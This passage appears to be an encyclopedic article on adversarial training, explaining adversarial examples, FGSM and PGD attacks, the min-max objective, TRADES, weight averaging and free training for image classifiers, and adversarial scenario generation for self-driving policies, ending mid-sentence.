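# Adversarial Training for Neural Networks and for Autonomous Driving

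## What adversarial training is, for image classifiers and for driving

Adversarial training is a machine-learning method for making a model less likely to fail. During training, an algorithm searches for inputs or situations in which the model currently fails, and the model learns from these cases, either alongside ordinary data or instead of it. Researchers first developed the method for neural networks that classify images, which can mislabel a picture after a very small change. More recent work applies it to self-driving vehicles. The algorithm controls other cars, cyclists or pedestrians in a simulator to create dangerous but possible situations for training the driving software.

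### Adversarial examples

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. An image classifier takes pixel values $x$ and outputs a score for each possible label. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how far the output under weights $\theta$ is from the correct label $y$. The loss is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows how the loss changes as each weight changes, and training uses it to adjust the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss.

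Backpropagation, which computes this gradient, can also compute the gradient with respect to the input (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*). The input gradient shows how to change each pixel to increase the loss while the weights stay fixed. Most attacks on image classifiers rely on it.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change $r$, measured by its length, that would make a network give an image $x$ a label of their choosing. Every pixel of the changed image $x + r$ had to stay within its valid range. Solving this problem exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so they approximated a solution with a standard numerical optimiser. The method worked for every network and every sample they studied. The paper shows randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, a well-known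 image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, beside near-identical copies that it labelled "ostrich". They used the name adversarial examples for such inputs, which someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong.

Two of their measurements show that networks are much more vulnerable to adversarial changes than to random noise. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, random noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits still left about half of them correctly classified. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The changes also carried over between networks. Examples that the researchers computed against one small network caused a 20.3% error rate on another that they had trained separately, while larger random noise caused no errors.

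Attacks on learned classifiers predate the work of Szegedy and his co-authors. The review by Xu and colleagues cites 2004 work on the security of naive Bayes classifiers, a simple statistical method, and a 2010 study of a spam filter. Szegedy and his co-authors later showed that deep image networks, then the most accurate available, failed on changes too small to see.

Researchers still dispute why this happens. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed it to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. Suppose a model adds up $n$ pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of average size $m$. If every pixel changes by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by $\varepsilon m n$. With many thousands of pixels, this increase is large even when $\varepsilon$ is small. Random noise changes the sum far less because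 its effects mostly cancel.

From this reasoning they derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ for every pixel along the sign of the gradient:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

With pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the method raised the error of an MNIST network from about 1% to 89.4%. The explanation for why the attack works has held up less well than the attack itself. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear in the region around an input. It found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear pieces of the network, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) cites five other attempts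 at an explanation. Adversarial training can be done without a settled explanation because it only requires a way to find adversarial examples.

### Training as a min-max problem

Szegedy and his co-authors had already tried training on adversarial examples. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed it into the training data. Test error on clean digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with a conventional penalty on large weights. But each adversarial example needed its own slow optimisation, which made large experiments impractical.

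FGSM removed that obstacle. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of two losses, one on the clean image and one on its FGSM version, and recomputed the FGSM images with the current weights throughout training. The error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Control networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM examples, depending on the type of noise, so the benefit came from choosing changes to increase the model's loss. Ordinary data augmentation adds shifted or otherwise transformed images of the kind developers expect in use, whereas adversarial examples rarely occur naturally.

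The 17.9% figure applies only to the attack that produced the training examples. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) recounts that attacks with several smaller steps later defeated this kind of training. A defence therefore needs a goal that does not depend on a particular attack.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, supplied one by starting from the threat model, the set $S$ of changes that the attacker may make. The usual choice for images allows any change in which no pixel value moves by more than a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. A common budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. Normal training looks for weights with a low expected loss over the data distribution $D$. Adversarial training looks for weights with a low expected *worst-case*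 loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the inner problem. This is the attacker's task of finding, with the weights fixed, the allowed change $\delta$ that most increases the loss on this image. The outer problem is the minimisation over the weights. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, the training program runs an attack against the current weights, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient steps and clips the change back into the budget after each one. The program then updates the weights using the gradient of the loss at the altered images.

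For one simple model the inner problem has an exact answer, which Goodfellow and colleagues used to build intuition. Logistic regression separates two classes, here handwritten 3s and 7s, with a single set of weights $w$ and an offset $b$. With labels $y = \pm 1$, its loss is $\log(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b)})$. The worst allowed change moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ against the correct label, which adds $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights to the exponent:

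$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)}\right)$$

Minimising this expression is adversarial training with a perfect attacker. Without such training, even a model this simple is vulnerable. One had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under attack at $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

Deep networks have no such formula, which limits what the min-max objective can guarantee. If the true inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed change will fool the network on it. But an attack finds only some damaging change, not necessarily the worst one, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the maximum, and a low loss may mean either a robust network or a weak attack. The guarantee also covers only changes in $S$. Strips of tape on a stop sign, which have confused road-sign classifiers, change a few pixels drastically and so fall outside a budget of 8/255 per pixel.

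Two figures describe the result of such training. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a specified attack within a specified budget, and it means little unless both are given. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Wong and colleagues list the Mądry group's network at 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255.

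Adversarial training is different from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce realistic data by competing with another that learns to tell its output from real data. The aim of these networks is not robustness to attack.

### From pixels to traffic

In driving research, the ego vehicle is the one controlled by the system being studied. Its driving policy is the function that turns what it observes into steering and acceleration, or into a planned path. A scenario consists of a road layout, the starting positions of all road users and their later movements. The policy receives a reward as it drives. For example, in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), the reward rises with progress along the route and keeping to the target speed, and drops sharply for a collision or leaving the road.

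Simulators differ in how other traffic behaves. In log replay, other road users repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the ego vehicle does. If the policy brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may drive into it. In closed-loop simulation, the ego vehicle's actions change what happens next, so a mistake can lead to a worse situation seconds later. Adversarial training for driving keeps the min-max form but uses total reward in place of loss. The policy is trained to raise the reward, and the adversary controls other road users to lower it.

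The motives for adversarial training differ between the two fields, though. Natural photographs almost never contain adversarial pixel patterns, and the concern with image classifiers is a deliberate attacker or a hidden flaw. Dangerous traffic does occur naturally, but too rarely for a driving system to learn from it.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gives American rates for 2013 of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. That is about one death in 92 million miles. Serious crashes are rare even in large fleets. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports about 220 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026. It also reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 47. Those rounded company figures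 imply about 50 expected crashes and about three actual ones, which provide very little training data.

Situations that are merely unusual are also scarce. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs for difficult cases such as construction zones, objects on the road and vehicles cutting in. Their automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of those, leaving 0.03% of the original mileage.

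Recording more driving is of limited help, because the rarity of critical events also makes the gradient estimate noisier. Liu and Feng show this in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) for any model trained on gradients averaged over a batch of samples. Suppose a fraction $p$ of samples is safety-critical, and the rest contribute nothing to the gradient on average but add noise. Then the variance of the estimate is at least $1/p$ times what it would be if training set the contribution of every ordinary sample to zero. With one critical sample in a million, the variance is at least a million times larger.

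The proof assumes that gradients are about equally large in critical and ordinary samples, which the two researchers consider plausible mainly at the start of training, so the factor is a rough guide. They describe the growth as exponential because they measure rarity in powers of ten, but the relation to $p$ itself is inverse proportion. The problem still grows as the system improves, since a safer policy produces fewer failures to learn from.

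In a longer preprint, Liu and Feng (2022) argue that training needs near misses as well as crash records, because the gradient depends on the contrast between actions that led to a crash and actions that avoided one. An adversary in a simulator can produce many crashes and near misses by making the critical fraction $p$ as large as the training requires.

| | Image classifier | Driving policy |
|---|---|---|
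| Target of the attack | The label for a single image | A sequence of driving decisions |
| What the adversary may change | Pixel values | The movements of other road users, sometimes their starting positions |
| What limits the adversary | A perturbation budget, for instance 8/255 per pixel value | Physics, the road layout, and how likely the movements are in ordinary traffic |
| What counts as failure | A wrong label | A collision, leaving the road, or a low total reward |

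The analogy between images and driving is weakest in the limits placed on the adversary. A pixel budget is a single number, and a small enough budget doesn't change the correct label, so a photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Traffic has no equivalent limit, because a lorry that swerves across the lane a few metres ahead may obey the laws of physics and still leave the ego vehicle no safe action. The policy can't learn anything from such a scenario.

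### Finding failures, testing and training

Research in both fields uses the word "adversarial" for three activities that need different evidence. The first is finding failures, which means searching for cases in which a fixed system goes wrong, as Szegedy and his co-authors did when they altered images slightly so that a classifier labeled them as ostriches. A single failure proves that a weakness exists, but the number of failures found doesn't show how often the weakness would matter in use, because the cases were chosen for being failures.

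Testing measures a fixed system under stated conditions to support a claim about its performance. Robust accuracy is one such measurement. For vehicles, the natural measure is failures per mile, which takes a long time to measure because failures are rare. Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To speed up such validation, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the background traffic and left the system under test unchanged.

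Adversarial training changes the system itself. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* criticises earlier work on generating rare events for often stopping at stress tests and validation, without improving the policy. Once a policy has trained on a set of failures, that set loses most of its value as a test, because the policy may have learned to handle those scenarios and little else. Similarly, a network that resists FGSM can still be fooled by an attack with more steps.

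## Choosing an attack and running standard adversarial training

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack in adversarial training, builds up a change $\delta$ to the image $x$ as follows:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and clipping keeps the perturbation within the budget $\varepsilon$. FGSM is the special case with one step of size $\alpha = \varepsilon$ from the unaltered image. Before training starts, the practitioner has to choose the threat model, the budget, the step size, the number of steps, the starting point and the loss.

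### Settings of the attack

The threat model matters most, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) claims good robustness only against the kind of change used in training. The usual per-pixel limit is easy to enforce by clipping each pixel. Mądry and colleagues used it as a rough stand-in for visual similarity and called for better ones. The main alternative limits the overall length of the change (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes), so an attacker can alter a few pixels strongly if the rest barely change.

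The Mądry group used a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST, both on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. MNIST allows a larger budget because its digits are almost purely black and white and stay readable under large changes. Above 0.5 the task becomes impossible, because the attacker can turn every image the same grey. Their networks did as well or better at budgets below the training value, but accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply just above it. The training budget should therefore be at least as large as the biggest change the network must withstand. Papers write the CIFAR-10 budget as 8 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, or as 8/255 or 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, and mixing up the scales makes the budget 255 times too large or too small.

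The number of steps needed depends on the step size and the budget. Small steps follow the bends of the loss more closely, but there must be enough of them to reach the edge of the budget. The Mądry group's seven steps of 2/255 cover 14/255, which is enough to reach the edge from the centre but slightly too little to cross from one edge to the other. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) used ten steps of the same size, which can cross the full width.

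Longer attacks help little during training, because the loss stops rising after a few steps and each extra step takes time. Shorter attacks can reduce robustness more than weaker tests show. Pang and colleagues tested a rule that ends the attack on an image early. Clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to as much as 86.6%, and accuracy under 10-step PGD fell by less than one point. Under AutoAttack, a stronger standard test, accuracy fell from 48.5% to between 46.0% and 46.6%.

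With a random start, PGD begins from a random change within the budget, so the network trains on different adversarial versions of an image in different passes through the data. The Mądry group ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the end points were far apart but had very similar losses. One start per image is therefore enough in training, especially since each pass uses a new one.

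The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The attack raises this loss, and the weight update then lowers it.

### A linear classifier by hand

A classifier with three inputs shows what a single attack step does. Let the weights be $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ with no offset, the input $x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4)$ and the true label $+1$. The score is

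$$2(0.6) - 1(0.2) + 0.5(0.4) = 1.2$$

For the label $+1$, the score equals the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-1.2}) \approx 0.26$.

The gradient of this loss with respect to the input is about $(-0.46, 0.23, -0.12)$. FGSM keeps only the signs, $(-1, +1, -1)$. With a budget of 0.1 per input, it produces $(0.5, 0.3, 0.3)$, and the new margin is $1.0 - 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.85$. The margin falls by 0.35, which is 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights ($0.1 \times 3.5$), and the loss rises to $\log(1 + e^{-0.85}) \approx 0.36$.

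No other allowed change lowers the margin more, because each input contributes separately to the score and FGSM has moved each one as far as the budget permits in the harmful direction. The loss always rises when the margin falls, so this change also gives the highest loss. The label flips only when the budget exceeds $1.2 / 3.5 \approx 0.34$. If the budget of 0.1 instead limited the overall length of the change, the margin would fall by only about 0.23, so a budget can't be interpreted without its threat model.

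In a deep network the gradient itself changes as the input moves. Suppose the margin on some image depends on a change $\delta$ to one input as

$$1 - 2\delta + 6\max(0,\ \delta - 0.05)$$

where the last term comes from a unit that switches on at $\delta = 0.05$. At the clean image the margin falls as $\delta$ grows, so FGSM jumps to $\delta = 0.1$. There the margin is 1.1, higher than before the attack. Two PGD steps of 0.025 stop at the bend and bring it down to 0.9.

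Training on FGSM images can make this weakness much worse. On CIFAR-10, the Mądry group's wide network trained this way correctly classified 90.3% of clean images and 95.1% of FGSM images, but none of the images produced by seven-step PGD. The group concluded that FGSM produces such a narrow range of changes that the network overfits to them. With smaller budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar changes.

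### PGD training line by line

One update of PGD training, as Mądry and colleagues set it out in 2017, goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images $x$ with labels $y$.
2. For each image, draw a starting change $\delta$ at random, with every pixel between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at $x + \delta$ with respect to the image, keeping the weights fixed.
4. Move $\delta$ by $\alpha$ along the sign of that gradient, clip it to the budget, and clip $x + \delta$ to valid pixel values.
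5. Repeat lines 3 and 4 until the attack has taken $k$ steps.
6. Compute the loss at the final $x + \delta$, take its gradient with respect to the weights while keeping $\delta$ fixed, and update the weights.

PGD training uses clean images only as starting points for the attack and computes the loss on the adversarial images alone. Goodfellow and colleagues had averaged the clean and adversarial losses.

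Lines 3 and 6 determine the training time. Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary weight update. With $k$ attack steps for each update, training takes about $k + 1$ times as long as usual. That is eight times as long for PGD-7 and eleven times for PGD-10, so a network that normally trains in three hours needs a day or more.

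The network also has to be large enough. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, even though ordinary training could have made them accurate. On CIFAR-10, the Mądry group's main network had layers ten times as wide as their simpler one, and it scored 7.9 points higher on clean images and 2.1 points higher under 20-step PGD.

Ordinary training settings can matter as much as the attack. Pang and colleagues compared more than twenty published methods and found that the settings differed widely, even between papers that used the same network design. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, mattered most. Published values ranged from $1 \times 10^{-4}$ to $5 \times 10^{-4}$, and a slightly different value could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. They recommend $5 \times 10^{-4}$.

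Plain gradient descent with momentum gave 48.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.0% for Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Gradually raising the learning rate or the budget at the start of training made almost no difference.

One baseline for CIFAR-10 uses batches of 128 images and 110 epochs (passes through the training data). The learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold after epoch 100 and again after epoch 105. The baseline keeps the weights with the best accuracy under PGD rather than the final weights, because robust accuracy on new images can fall late in training (robust overfitting). It is better to choose these weights on held-out validation images, so that the test set stays unused.

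The batch normalisation mode used during the attack is easy to overlook. Batch normalisation layers rescale values inside the network using either the averages of the current batch (training mode) or stored averages (evaluation mode). Pang and colleagues found that running the attack in evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points across six network designs and changed robust accuracy by less than 0.6 points. They caution that their findings may not carry over to other datasets.

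### Why the altered image can update the weights

Line 6 treats the change $\delta$ as a constant, although the attacker's best change depends on the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as a limitation of training on FGSM images. The derivative of the sign function is either zero or undefined, so the weight gradient cannot account for how the attack will change when the weights are updated.

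Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, gives conditions under which ignoring the reaction is correct. Write the worst-case loss on one image as $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$. Suppose that $L$ is differentiable in the weights, that this gradient varies continuously with both $\theta$ and $\delta$, and that $S$ is closed and bounded. If a single change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

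$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y)$$

A tiny change in the weights directly changes the loss at the worst-case perturbation $\delta^*$. It may also change which perturbation is worst, but that shift adds nothing to the gradient because $\delta^*$ already maximized the loss.

For the linear classifier, differentiating the exact worst-case logistic loss with respect to the weights gives about $-0.30 \times (0.5, 0.3, 0.3)$, the same as the ordinary gradient computed with the altered input $(0.5, 0.3, 0.3)$ held fixed. One update with a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to about $(2.15, -0.91, 0.59)$. This raises the worst-case margin from 0.85 to 0.98 and lowers the worst-case loss from 0.36 to 0.32.

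Deep networks violate the conditions in several ways. Most contain units with a kink, such as ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Mądry and colleagues argue that in practice training never lands exactly on a kink. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a more general form of the theorem that covers functions with kinks, but this form still requires a truly optimal $\delta$.

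Danskin's theorem requires a global maximum of the loss, but PGD finds only a local one. The Mądry group therefore applies the theorem to a smaller region in which that local maximum is the highest point. The training update then lowers the loss for an attacker confined to that region, but an attacker who searches elsewhere may still succeed.

A subtler problem arises when several changes to the input are equally damaging. Mądry and colleagues inferred from the theorem that the gradient at *any* inner maximiser gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, provided it isn't zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. The error is easy to reproduce with one input $x = 0.05$, label $+1$, weight $w = 0$ and a budget of 0.1. The score is zero whatever the attacker does, so all changes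 are equally damaging. If the attack returns $\delta = +0.1$, the update uses the input 0.15 and raises $w$. But once $w$ is positive, the attacker can make the score negative by choosing $\delta = -0.1$, so the worst-case loss rises however small the update is.

Exact ties are improbable in a deep network, but near-ties may be common, since the random restarts found many distant maxima with similar losses. Latorre and colleagues propose computing the weight gradients for several adversarial examples and searching for the combination that gives the steepest real descent. In the one-input case, the gradients for $\delta = +0.1$ and $\delta = -0.1$ cancel when mixed in the ratio one to three. This correctly leaves the weight unchanged, because $w = 0$ is already the best weight.

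On CIFAR-10, their method improved robustness faster early in training and was more stable. Standard PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and they say that current theory cannot explain why. The evidence for line 6 is therefore mainly experimental. In the Mądry group's runs, the loss on adversarial training images fell steadily, and the trained networks resisted attacks that FGSM-trained networks did not.

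### TRADES

In PGD training, the only way to adjust how much clean accuracy the network gives up is to change the attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) added a separate setting for this in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the errors under attack into images the network already gets wrong and images it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an allowed change to push them across.

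Reducing the errors a classifier makes on clean inputs can increase the errors that appear only under attack, and vice versa. In a toy example, the inputs lie on a line, and the correct label alternates between segments of width $\varepsilon$, the farthest an attack can move an input. A classifier that follows the segments makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attack can push every input across a boundary and make the classifier fail on all of them. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, with or without an attack.

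Their method, TRADES, gives each group its own term in the loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

$f_\theta(x)$ is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the labels. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$ measures how far one list is from another and is zero when they are equal. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second penalises any difference between the probabilities before and after the attack. Zhang and colleagues write the weight $\beta$ as $1/\lambda$.

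Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the altered image. The clean loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With $\beta = 1$ the total loss is 0.33, and with $\beta = 6$ it is 1.46, nearly all of it from the drop in confidence. PGD training would use only the loss on the altered image, which is 0.51.

TRADES changes the PGD loop so that the attack maximises the divergence. Both the divergence and its gradient are zero at the unaltered image, so an attack starting there would never move. TRADES therefore adds a small amount of random noise to the image first. It takes slightly more computation than PGD training with the same number of steps, because the weight update also processes the clean image.

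Zhang and colleagues varied $\beta$ on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, and a budget of 0.031:

| Weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Each added point of robust accuracy requires giving up more clean accuracy as $\beta$ grows. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, while going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, an easier task, raising $\beta$ over the same range lowered clean accuracy by only about a quarter of a point. A $\beta$ of 6 has become customary for CIFAR-10, and *SORA* (2026) still uses it, with a 10-step attack.

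Zhang and colleagues reported that TRADES, with a larger network and $\beta = 6$, reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the Mądry group's network. Much of that gap may have come from other training settings. Pang and colleagues reported that in later benchmarks PGD training, if stopped early enough, matched almost all the proposed improvements, including TRADES. They also found that the original TRADES code and a later PGD implementation differed in weight decay, random start and batch-normalisation mode, and that these details alone could shift robust accuracy by about five points. When they retrained TRADES with better settings, it achieved the best AutoAttack results published by then.

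PGD training is the simpler choice when robust accuracy under one fixed budget is the only goal. TRADES is preferable when clean accuracy must stay above some level, because $\beta$ can be tuned to keep it there. It also suits projects with many unlabelled images, since the divergence term doesn't use the label.

### Weight averaging

A common addition to either method is to keep a running average of the weights and use that average as the finished network. After each update the program computes

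$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ are the current weights and $\theta'$ the average. With $\tau = 0.9995$ the average reaches back over roughly the last 2,000 updates, which is about five epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. It takes memory for a second copy of the weights and almost no time. Training itself continues from $\theta$, so the average does not affect its course. The stored averages in batch-normalisation layers belong to the old weights, though, and *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that recomputing them makes longer averaging periods usable.

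Averaging the weights smooths out the noise of individual updates. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), it raised robust accuracy and kept it at the higher level for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point matters less. Early stopping is still needed, though. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) found that the averaged weights also got worse after the learning rate dropped, as the average gradually lost the earlier, better weights.

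By 2026, averaging was a routine part of adversarial training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) report that PGD training on CIFAR-10 reaches 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack without averaging and 50.5% with it, while clean accuracy falls from 85.4% to 82.4%. Averaging may not account for the whole difference, since they also write that they applied both averaging and softened training labels to every method. The benefit also depends on the attack used in training. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) added plain averaging to single-step training with a random start and found no gain in robustness.

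## Cutting the cost with free and single-step training

PGD-7 uses seven of every eight passes through the network to find adversarial changes. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that training the Mądry group's wide CIFAR-10 network this way took about four days on one graphics processor (GPU). The two research groups it cites for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, used 53 and 128 GPUs. Faster methods get more use out of each pass, make fewer passes, or reuse adversarial changes from earlier in training.

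### Free adversarial training

Backpropagation works backwards from the loss through every layer. Ordinary training stops once it has the weight gradients, although the gradient for the pixels is only one short step further. PGD training computes both kinds of gradient too, but in separate passes. Shafahi and colleagues take both from the same pass:

1. Before training starts, set the change $\delta$ to zero.
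2. Take a batch of images $x$ with labels $y$, and keep the $\delta$ left over from the previous batch.
3. Run one forward and one backward pass at $x + \delta$, and read off the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels.
4. Update the weights with the first gradient.
5. Add $\varepsilon$ times the sign of the second gradient to $\delta$, and clip the result to the budget.
6. Repeat lines 3 to 5 on the same batch until it has had $m$ passes, then go to the next batch.

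PGD training finishes the attack and then runs another pass to update the weights. Free training uses the same pass to compute each attack step and update the weights, so the weight update is based on the image before that step.

However, one pass gives only one attack step, which makes a weak attack. The repetition in line 6, called minibatch replay, strengthens it. On the first replay, $\delta$ was still computed for other images. On the second, it contains one step aimed at the current images, and with $m = 8$ the last replay trains on a change built from seven such steps. Each step uses slightly older weights than the update that follows it. With $m = 1$, the network would train only on changes meant for other images.

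To keep the total work constant, the method divides the number of epochs by $m$. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or 391 batches of 128. The budget of 200 epochs with $m = 8$ works out as follows:

- Free training goes through the data $200 / 8 = 25$ times and replays each batch 8 times. That makes $25 \times 391 \times 8 = 78{,}200$ passes and as many weight updates.
- PGD-7 goes through the data 200 times and also makes $200 \times 391 = 78{,}200$ updates, but each takes 8 passes, or 625,600 in all.

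Free training therefore needs one-eighth as many passes as PGD training, the same number as ordinary training. The measured saving is slightly less than eightfold, at about 6.9 times, partly because PGD's attack steps can skip the weight gradients. Free training also provides less variety, since each image appears in 25 freshly drawn batches instead of 200.

Shafahi and colleagues compared several values of $m$ on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

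| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, $m = 2$ | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, $m = 4$ | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, $m = 8$ | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, $m = 10$ | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

Raising $m$ takes no extra time, but each increase lowers clean accuracy, and increases beyond $m = 8$ no longer improve robustness. Replay itself causes some of the loss in clean accuracy. Networks trained with replay on unaltered images also lost clean accuracy as $m$ grew, though at $m = 16$ it was still higher than the PGD-7 network's.

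The table is mainly of historical interest, because its PGD-7 row uses a network that the Mądry group trained and released before anyone had worked out good settings for PGD training, and because the tests predate AutoAttack. The comparison on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, is better matched, because Shafahi and colleagues trained the PGD networks themselves. On CIFAR-100, free training with $m = 8$ reached 62.1% clean and 25.9% robust accuracy, against 59.9% and 22.8% for PGD-7.

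Free training gives repeatable results. Over five CIFAR-10 runs with $m = 8$, robust accuracy under PGD with 20 random restarts averaged 46.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

Free training made adversarial training on ImageNet feasible on a single workstation with four P100 GPUs, where a 50-layer network (ResNet-50) took less than 50 hours to train. The perturbation budget was 2/255, a quarter of the usual one for CIFAR-10. Ordinary training gave 76.0% clean accuracy and almost 0% under 100-step PGD, while free training with $m = 4$ gave 64.4% and 43.4%.

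More replays lowered both accuracies, to 58.1% and 40.0% at $m = 8$, probably because they left too few passes through the data. The ImageNet run had a budget of 92 epochs, which allows 23 passes at $m = 4$ and fewer than 12 at $m = 8$. A value of $m$ that suits CIFAR-10 may therefore be too high for another dataset or a shorter run.

With the budget doubled to 4/255, two-step PGD training beat free training by 4.5 points of robust accuracy and 3.9 points of clean accuracy, but took about 3.5 times as long. Shafahi and colleagues then used free training on a 152-layer network, which took 2.4 times as long to train as the 50-layer one. It reached 36.0% robust accuracy, close to the 36.3% of the 50-layer network trained with PGD, in about 30% less training time, but the larger network is slower to run.

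Free training uses the same pass for the attack and the weight update, so both must use the same batch normalisation mode. Pang and colleagues had found that running the attack in evaluation mode, with stored averages, improves clean accuracy. But *Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022), which used a shared pass to improve recognition of ordinary and corrupted images, could not use that mode. With stored averages, training became unstable and the loss stopped being a valid number, so they switched to the averages of the current batch.

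### FGSM with a random start

Wong and colleagues noticed that free training resembles FGSM training, which had failed against multi-step attacks. Both take steps of the full size $\varepsilon$. One difference is that free training starts from the change left by the previous batch. That change was computed for other images, so they suspected that it helps only because it isn't zero. If so, a random change should work as well. For each image their method draws a random change $u$ within the budget and takes one step from there:

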